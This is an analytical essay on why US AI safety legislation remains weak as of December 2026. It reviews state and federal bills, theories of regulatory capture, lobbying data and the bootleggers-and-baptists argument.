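# Why AI safety legislation is weak: regulatory capture, political retaliation and rival explanations

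## What has passed, what has stalled, and what "weak" means

AI safety legislation requires AI developers to guard against severe harm from their systems, such as help with building a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system acting outside its operators' control. Nearly all US proposals target the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Statutes call these companies frontier developers and usually define them by the computing power used to train a model and the company's revenue. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The main House draft of 2026 uses the same revenue threshold, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

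Polls show broad public support for rules on AI, but Congress has passed no AI safety law. The three states that regulate frontier developers mostly require them to publish and report information, leaving the companies to write their own safety standards.

People who follow AI safety legislation disagree about why it is weak. Some blame regulatory capture, which means steering rules to serve a private interest rather than the public interest. One version of this charge is that companies dilute rules that would bind them, and another is that established companies welcome strict rules because rivals find them harder to comply with. Others point to political retaliation, the use of government power or campaign money to punish a person or company for a stance on policy. Others think campaigners chose the wrong language when they argued from safety and catastrophe. A more mundane explanation is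 that Congress finds it hard to pass laws about anything. Choosing among these explanations depends partly on what counts as weak, and the record is more mixed than that word suggests.

### The record to December 2026

Much of the federal dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A preemptive law can replace state rules with a federal one. It can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from regulating for some years without setting a federal rule.

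| Date | Measure | Main duty or effect | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Developers take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| May to July 2025 | Federal moratorium, inside the tax and spending bill | States may not enforce many AI laws for ten years (five in the last version) | The Senate struck it out, 99–1 |
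| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers gain protection | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| Late 2025 | Second federal preemption attempt, through the annual defence bill | States may not enforce many AI laws | Negotiators left it out; President Trump signed an executive order calling for one national framework |
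| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| March 2026 | Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | One federal rulebook, with a duty of care on developers and safeguards for minors | Not enacted |
| June and July 2026 | House draft (Great American Artificial Intelligence Act), then the FRONTIER Act | Public frameworks, independent audits, incident reports; the draft also preempts state laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July; not enacted |
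| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Duties like New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Senate talks (Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune) | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, override of state AI laws | Talks stalled by 29 September; not enacted |

Three of the four state bills in the table are law, and the newest, Illinois's SB 315, is in one respect the strictest. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that state rules only ever get weaker.

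At the federal level, a measure the industry wanted also failed badly. Technology leaders backed the 2025 moratorium to avoid a patchwork of state requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), and the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked. Republicans as well as Democrats opposed it. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) listed four Republican senators among its most ardent opponents, and CFO Dive reported that 17 Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, later told Fox News that discussions on another attempt were continuing and that the White House was "driving" them. That attempt also failed in Congress. The executive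 order that followed could direct federal agencies but could not repeal state statutes.

In 2026 federal proposals began pairing preemption with duties on companies. In March Blackburn, one of the four Republicans who had fought the moratorium, presented her draft as a way to write the President's executive order into law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in the House with four colleagues from both parties. A safety group complained the same day that it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days earlier the President had signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call noted.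 In July the House sponsors took the frontier provisions out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The duties in that bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

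In September, a resigning Anthropic researcher's public warning about human extinction put the subject at the top of the news. Members of Congress had by then introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought only one of the efforts had a chance before 2027, a text that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government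 block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On paper, it was stronger than anything a state has enacted.

It was a realistic prospect for less than three weeks. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage even to introduce a bill before the November election. Newsquawk, a market-news service, relayed a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only thing Congress might plausibly do before the vote was pass a "relatively toothless" measure on how AI affects household electricity bills. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee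 published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both were statements of position more than bills likely to advance soon.

The election gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. The lame-duck session, in which the old Congress still sits, had produced no AI safety law by early December. The annual defence bill is the most likely place for a late addition, because Congress passes one every year and members add unrelated measures to it. The 8 December text of the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water-projects act and a forestry act. None of its nine divisions is an AI framework, although a smaller AI provision would go in the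 ninth, "Other Matters". Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treated a federal standard as something the next Congress might pass.

### How a bill becomes law, and where money comes in

A federal bill starts in a committee, whose chair largely decides whether members ever vote on it. It needs only a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so most bills need support from both parties. The main exception is budget bills, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, provided that each provision is really about taxing or spending. An official called the parliamentarian advises the Senate on whether provisions meet this rule. Because of the rule, supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI regulation tied it to federal broadband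 money. A state with its own AI rules risked losing funds, so the ban could pass as a spending condition.

Both chambers must then pass the same text. The President may veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out that even with a Democratic majority in 2027, any AI bill will still have to survive the veto of an administration that also wants light regulation. Bills die when a Congress ends. This one ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors of H.R. 9925 will then have to introduce it again.

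States work in much the same way, except that the legislatures relevant here have no 60-vote rule and the governor holds the veto. In New York, the governor can also negotiate amendments with the legislature as a condition of signing a bill, as Governor Kathy Hochul did with the RAISE Act.

Private money can affect AI legislation through lobbying and elections. Lobbying is paid work to persuade officials, most often about a bill's wording or whether it advances. Federal law requires lobbyists to report each quarter what they earned or spent and which issues they worked on, but not which side they took. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its advertising can change who sits in the legislature. It can also change how current members vote if they expect to be targeted next, though this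 effect is much harder to observe.

### Four meanings of "weak"

People who call American AI law weak are often making different complaints.

People who call AI safety legislation weak may mean that there is no law at all. At the federal level, no statute tells a developer what to do before harm occurs, but general law, from fraud to product liability, still applies to AI companies. President Trump made that point in September when he posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported.

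People who call a law weak may mean that it is narrower than its first draft. This complaint fits regulatory capture most naturally, since it suggests that somebody took something out. But the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, the vetoed bill by the same California senator, but broader than its own early versions. The January 2025 text only stated an intent to legislate, and the late February text protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster but had no safety frameworks. Sponsors also sometimes write a first draft with clauses they expect to trade away.

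A third complaint is that a law has no means of enforcement. Enforcement depends on the size of the fines, who can impose them, whether an agency has the staff and the right to inspect, and whether injured people can sue. A law can be weak in this sense even if it keeps every duty from its first draft.

Finally, a law may be weak because it falls short of the risk. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and many allied organisations named three minimum conditions for a federal framework: binding safety standards set by government rather than companies, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The signatories start from the premise that advanced AI poses catastrophic and perhaps existential risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson does not share that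 premise. He thinks warnings of human extinction are overstated, and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." This disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, so reading a statute cannot settle it.

Whether New York's RAISE Act is weak depends on which meaning is used. It is not weak by the first meaning, because it exists and binds the largest developers from January. It is weak compared with its earlier text, since the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and the current law allows only $1 million. Its enforcement is mixed, because the state can punish a violation but a company could treat the fine as a minor cost. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum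 first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and 0.01% for a company that earns $10 billion. Bad publicity might hurt a company more. Measured against the risk, the law fails ARI's test, since developers write their own safety frameworks and need no outside audit, but someone who shares Johnson's view of the danger could find the law unnecessary.

These meanings also need different explanations. A divided Senate can explain why there is no federal statute, but not why a fine in Albany fell by nine-tenths, which might be the result of a lobbying campaign that had no bearing on the Senate. Much of the argument over capture doesn't distinguish between the absence of a law and the weakening of one.

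### What an explanation has to do

A good explanation has to fit the timing. Presidential hostility to regulation may well be a large part of the federal failure in 2026, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Congress also passed no AI safety law in 2023 and 2024, under a president who favoured regulation. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, blaming Senate Republicans for abandoning more than a year of work after that year's election. Nor can the 60-vote rule alone explain why the Senate talks gained momentum and then stalled within September 2026, since the rule did not change.

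An explanation also has to account for which bills passed and which failed. If companies simply got what they wanted, the moratorium would have passed and the Illinois audit law would have failed. If safety arguments had no influence on lawmakers, three large states would probably not have used them to write statutes. The table shows a rough pattern in which governors signed bills based on disclosure and vetoed the one state bill based on a broad duty of care. But four bills are very few, and several explanations predict this pattern equally well. Companies resist liability more than paperwork, but so do cautious governors, even when no company lobbies them.

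When two explanations predict the same outcome, the remaining way to tell them apart is to examine how it came about. Political scientists call this process tracing. It tests a causal claim by checking whether each step the claim implies left evidence, in the right order. For example, the claim that a company diluted a bill implies that the company objected to a particular clause, that the objection reached someone with power over the text, and that the clause then changed. It also implies that the clause would have stayed the same if the company had not objected, which is the hardest step to establish and the easiest to skip.

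A claim that a company's objections got a clause removed from a bill is in serious trouble if the clause disappeared before the company objected. An objection that came first proves little, because companies object to most things. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), called this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. In the opposite case, which he called a smoking-gun test, finding the company's own wording in the amended bill would strongly support the claim, but its absence would not clear the company, because influence seldom leaves such direct evidence.

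The difference comes down to how likely the evidence is under each explanation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company caused the change ÷ chance of it if something else did)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's wording appears in 30% of the bill changes it caused and 3% of those it didn't. Finding the wording then multiplies the odds that the company caused a change by a factor of ten, while not finding it multiplies them by about 0.72 (0.70 ÷ 0.97). Nobody has real figures of this kind for AI bills, but the example shows why failing to find a company's wording is only weak evidence that the company had no influence.

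Some of the explanations should leave more evidence than others. Changes to a state bill show up in its successive public versions, and companies often put their objections in letters. A private threat may leave no record, and a bill that a legislator was too frightened to write leaves none. The lack of a record is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that threats deterred people. That also makes the claim easy to assert about any failed bill, so it needs positive evidence from someone in a position to know, such as a legislator who explains why they dropped a bill.

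## The case that companies weakened the rules

The most direct explanation for weak AI law is weakening capture, in which companies block, delay or dilute rules that would bind them. A handful of developers have more at stake in any particular clause of an AI bill than anyone else in the country. They can afford to fight over it, and they understand the technology far better than legislators do.

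The hypothesis that companies weakened the rules is a sensible starting point. Economists worked out why companies should tend to win fights over regulation long before AI safety was a political issue, although they had nearly the opposite problem in mind.

### Why a few companies can beat a large public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mostly for its benefit rather than the public's. Companies would like to use the government's powers to tax, forbid and compel, and Stigler thought they usually wanted one of four things: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or price-fixing. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*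 that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but people have associated the idea with Stigler ever since.

One of Stigler's examples is the limits that every state had placed on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly ran long hauls that trucks could not compete for, and where the roads were better. He attributed this pattern to a contest between organised interests, although a legislator who cared only about road damage would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

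An industry gains less from such favours than everyone else loses, so it is puzzling that a democracy grants them. Stigler answered that citizens cannot vote on every rule, so they elect representatives, give them wide discretion and mostly stop paying attention. According to ProMarket (2021), he took the rest of his answer from the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown why small groups of producers organise more easily than consumers. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that a shared benefit reaches people whether or not they helped to win it, so each person does better by leaving the work to others.

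Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The rule would cost $1 billion a year and bring $3 billion in benefits, so the country would be better off with it. Each developer could sensibly spend many millions to stop it. No individual would spend more than $10 to save it, and most would spend nothing, since one more letter to Congress changes very little and they would benefit from the rule whether or not they helped save it. The problem remains even for someone who thinks AI could kill them, because their letter still changes very little.

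Olson also saw a limit to the power of small groups. An industry is normally the only organised force on matters that concern it alone, but on questions that divide the whole country it faces unions and other large organisations and is much less powerful. This fits the AI record rather well. The 2025 moratorium on state laws became a national fight, and the industry's side lost overwhelmingly. The size of a fine in a New York bill or the definition of a reportable incident will not become one. If Olson was right, company influence should be strongest over the details of bills that pass and over bills that die in committee with little notice, and weakest over the bills that get the most news coverage.

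### What would count as proof

Stigler described companies that wanted regulation, but AI companies are accused of avoiding it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss extended the theory to cover both in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They call weakening capture, the deregulatory kind, "corrosive capture", and think most complaints about capture in recent decades have been about this kind.

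Preemption was one of their examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking regulators ruled that states could not apply their own mortgage laws to national banks. The 2025 AI moratorium would have worked similarly. But it failed, so it was only an attempt at capture, though it is evidence of what technology leaders wanted.

Carpenter and Moss set a three-part test for anyone who claims that capture has occurred. The accuser should:

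- state what the public interest is, in a form that someone else could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People who allege capture most often skip the last requirement. Carpenter and Moss describe an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railways. He expected the commission to come to share the railways' view. The letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted the railways could capture the commission,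 though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that they did.

Motive is also weak evidence. Nearly every developer would gain from a weaker rule, so motive cannot show whether a company got a clause removed or the clause was dropped for some other reason. A match between policy and what companies asked for is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, list innocent reasons for such a match. Lawmakers may be representing their constituents or giving reasonable weight to other features of the firms, or the public and the industry may want the same thing.

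For AI, the first difficulty is identifying the public interest. Carpenter has suggested, in ProMarket, inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. This works for a drug regulator, whose actions can be compared with its statute, but it helps little with AI safety, where there is no federal law. Anyone alleging capture needs another standard, such as opinion polls, a cost-benefit estimate, or a bill that a legislature passed before somebody weakened it. The $10 million fine in New York's original bill could serve as such a standard, but the governor who negotiated the amendments was also elected, so only some of the public's representatives wanted the higher figure.

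The second part of the test is easier to meet for state laws, which have earlier versions to compare, than for a federal law that nobody has enacted. On the third part, there is little doubt about intent and action, because technology leaders openly backed the moratorium and companies report their lobbying. The third part also requires causation, but the industry does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. For example, it is enough to show that a company's objections plausibly produced half of the cut in a fine.

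Even so, the political scientist Philip Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, his review of the book, that its editors found no case that clearly satisfies all three parts. Their nearest candidate was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not let any new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. If the proof is incomplete even there, incomplete proof about AI bills should not count heavily against the charge of capture, though it should make anyone who brings that charge less confident.

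Carpenter and Moss also think of capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system, and weak when the industry has reduced the public benefit but regulation still does more good than harm. Someone can therefore believe both that companies diluted California's SB 53 and that California is better off with it than without it. If the state AI laws are captured at all, weak capture seems the better description.

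### Capture without a regulator

The word "capture" suggests an agency whose officials side with the industry they regulate. The United States has no agency with the power to license or inspect frontier models, so there is little to capture in that sense. According to Wallach, Richard Posner, a federal judge who contributed to the book, wondered whether it would be clearer to retire the term. Posner pointed out that the original theorists were writing about agencies that each governed one industry and could behave like its cartel. Since the 1970s, agencies organised around a subject, such as the environment, have become prominent, and people mostly argue about how strict they should be.

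The lack of an AI agency does not seriously weaken the argument that companies captured AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss define capture to cover laws as well as their application, and legislatures set most of the truck limits that Stigler studied. A company that gets a duty deleted from a bill has less need to capture the official who would have enforced it.

A more serious problem is that voters choose legislators and presidents. Carpenter and Moss concede that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own. Wallach describes a similar argument about mine safety by two other contributors, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer. In their view, enforcement that critics blamed on a captured agency rose and fell with the party in power, and so reflected "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". The same could be true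 of AI. President Trump's administration has voided safety restrictions from the Biden years and moved against state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Companies wanted much of this, but a president who dislikes regulation might want it too, even without lobbying. Technology executives have also given heavily to causes close to the President, which makes it harder to separate what voters chose from what donors paid for.

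There is also reason to be wary of the accusation of capture. Wallach complains that calling an agency captured lets the accuser skip explaining why a policy is bad, since anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of the industry. Susan Webb Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data from 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups apply the label differently depending on whether they won. She hypothesizes that groups that fail to get what they want are more likely to call the process captured. AI safety campaigners have often lost, so their sense that companies rigged the process is weak evidence that companies did, though they may still be right.

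### What researchers have counted

Two studies have looked for capture in AI policy specifically. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too much over others. They most often named six channels of influence:

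| Channel | Roughly what it means | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
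| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

The numbers show how many interviewees mentioned a channel and don't measure how much it matters, so a channel that only seven raised could still be the most effective. The paper dates from October 2024, before the moratorium fight and the second Trump administration. Its most useful implication is that a company could have a great deal of influence that never appears in a filing, because lobbying disclosures cover only part of the advocacy row and almost nothing in the other five.

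In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of corporate capture from existing literature and media reports, then searched 100 news articles for examples. The articles dated from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances. The two most common categories were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

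This is a useful catalogue of methods, but it does little to explain why American AI law is weak. None of the four events was about an American bill, and breaking copyright law is different from weakening a safety rule. Treating "regulation stifles innovation" as capture also assumes that the speaker is wrong or insincere, but some regulation does stifle innovation. The first part of the Carpenter and Moss test applies here too. Without an independent account of the public interest, a researcher can't tell a captured argument from one they disagree with.

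Even a perfect count of attempts would not measure their effect. Companies might make 40 attempts to weaken a bill in one state and see it pass unchanged, while a single phone call in another state leads the sponsor to withdraw a bill. More attempts can easily go with less effect, because companies fight hardest against rules that look likely to pass, and a company that already has the law it wants does not need to lobby. To measure influence, a researcher has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the attempt, and news articles do not contain that comparison. The team acknowledged this limit in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, saying they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens, though they thought the attempts hinted at it.

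### What the lobbying figures measure

The best-known number in this debate comes from Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched five years of federal disclosures and found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The count includes anyone who mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres in at least one filing during the year, even if they worked mostly on other issues, such as taxes.

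Tanglis and O'Grady also counted 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client for 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these, and unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients for the rest. This imbalance is roughly what Olson would have predicted, and it is probably the strongest part of the lobbying evidence.

But the organisations lobbying on AI have different interests. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on AI issues (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55) and the accounting software company Intuit (51). The American Hospital Association, the chipmaker Nvidia and Walmart each had 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of the biggest clients. Many of the organisations on it use AI or sell electricity to people who do, and have no obvious interest in whether a frontier developer must report an incident within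 72 hours or 15 days.

Some groups are lobbying against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. An association of composers and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens many established groups, including lawyers, educators and health care providers, and that any of them might try to sway an AI regulator.

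Other companies in the totals want more oversight. Federal filings omit which side a lobbyist took, so lobbying for mandatory audits looks the same as lobbying Congress to forbid them. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) also lists copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement among the issues that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. Nobody has worked out how much of the 26% concerns safety law.

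Tanglis and O'Grady nonetheless write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their own figures make this hard to establish, because the number of lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and Congress passed no AI safety law in those years either. There was admittedly little to throttle before ChatGPT, but in that case a sudden rise in political interest in AI explains both the bills and the lobbyists.

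Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, but this total is a rough measure of spending on AI lobbying. It overstates the spending by counting the whole fee even when a filing covers AI and five other issues, and by using search terms such as "robotics", "smart glasses" and "internet of things". It also leaves out what companies report spending on their in-house lobbyists, and the fees of advisers who never register for a client. For example, the chief executive of one defence AI company told Bloomberg Government about using a lobbying firm for messaging strategy, and the firm does not have to disclose its fees for that work.

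Spending by individual companies is easier to interpret. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). A year earlier it had spent $5.8 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). So the largest spender barely changed its budget in the quarter when the Senate came closest to a safety bill. It spent more in the first quarter, $7.1 million. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's online safety and many other issues, and nobody outside the company knows how it divides the money.

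Lobbying spending by the specialist AI companies has grown much faster, from a smaller base. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, records for both, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before.

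All of these sources show a steep rise, but POGO's total is probably not comparable with the others. POGO put the third quarter 23% above the second, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, whereas Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gave a third-quarter total of nearly $6 million. The difference may come from how each source treats outside lobbying firms, whose reported income overlaps with their clients' reported spending.

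POGO quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article later notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Steinhauser is surely right that companies spend far more than safety groups do. However, the figures cannot show that all their money goes in one direction, and a theory that relies on the industry acting as a bloc has to account for its divisions. Wallach describes a case in which scholars overlooked such divisions. For years they said that radio broadcasters had captured a federal commission in 1927 and got it to keep rivals off the air. When Moss and a co-author went back to the record, they found that broadcasters had been split, and that some had been the strongest supporters of letting more stations in.

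### Expertise and the revolving door

Companies may not need to outspend anyone to influence the law if legislators depend on them to understand AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from those who have it, mostly the dominant technology companies. The paper treats this as a reason to be careful about regulating in haste, because the industry may end up writing the rushed laws. Campaigners for stricter law conclude from the same dependence that government needs its own experts.

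In a mathematical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which Wallach summarises, companies can largely dictate the terms of regulation when a subject is complicated enough, because only they know what a rule would do. In some versions of the model, a legislature does best by choosing a regulator sympathetic to the industry. Wallach doubts the model's assumptions that a government could learn the true effects of a rule if it spent enough, and that companies fully understand the harm they cause. The second assumption looks especially doubtful for AI, where developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. Still, developers do know things that a Senate office cannot easily find out, such as what an audit would cost and how long a test takes, and those facts decide many arguments about the wording of a bill.

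This kind of influence is very hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. If a company's engineer tells a legislator that a required test is impossible and the legislator deletes the requirement, the engineer may have misled the legislator or prevented a bad law. The record would be the same in either case, so someone with independent technical knowledge would have to check whether the engineer was right. Wallach raises this problem with an earlier study by Yackee, which inferred capture from business groups' sustained success in changing transport rules.

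James Kwak, a law professor, describes a less deliberate form of capture, which he calls cultural capture. Officials come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, and avoid conflict with people they meet often. Some of this plausibly happens in AI, where a founder's visit to a Senate office is a notable occasion. But Carpenter and Moss would still require evidence that companies intended this effect, and admiration for technology founders has many sources besides lobbying.

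Movement between government and industry, known as the revolving door, could strengthen all of these channels. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may treat it leniently, and a former official who joins it brings government contacts. Tanglis and O'Grady note that former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. They also list a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission who runs a consulting firm that represents data-centre companies. Bloomberg Government's article on AI lobbying quotes a lobbying-firm partner who used to advise Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and another lobbyist who worked on legislative affairs in Trump's first White House.

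There are many such jobs. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). However, the named cases are mostly about electricity and data centres, and they show where officials went after leaving. Evidence of weakening capture would have to show what an official did before leaving, for example that a committee aide removed an audit requirement while negotiating for a job with a developer. None of these accounts includes such a case for an AI safety bill.

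## The case that strict rules are themselves the capture

Many opponents of AI safety laws also complain of regulatory capture, but they see it in strict rules rather than weak ones. They argue that leading AI companies and the philanthropists who fund safety work play up the dangers of AI to win strict rules, which start-ups and developers of open models (models anyone can download and run) would struggle to follow. If the opponents are right, a legislator who blocks such a rule is protecting the public.

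This argument describes entry-barrier capture, which is closer to Stigler's theory than the complaint about diluted bills is, because he listed barriers against new competitors among the things companies want from government. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the opposite worry, that companies would weaken the rules.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle took a job in 1976 reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected companies to fight costly rules, and was confused to find that some were afraid he would get rid of them. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this by comparing it to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking, which gave the laws a respectable public purpose. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they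 made money when their legal competitors were closed for the day.

The two groups do not have to conspire, or even know about each other. The model also does not imply that the law is bad, because Sunday closing could have reduced drunkenness even while bootleggers profited. Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is most useful as a reason to check whether the details of a rule favour somebody.

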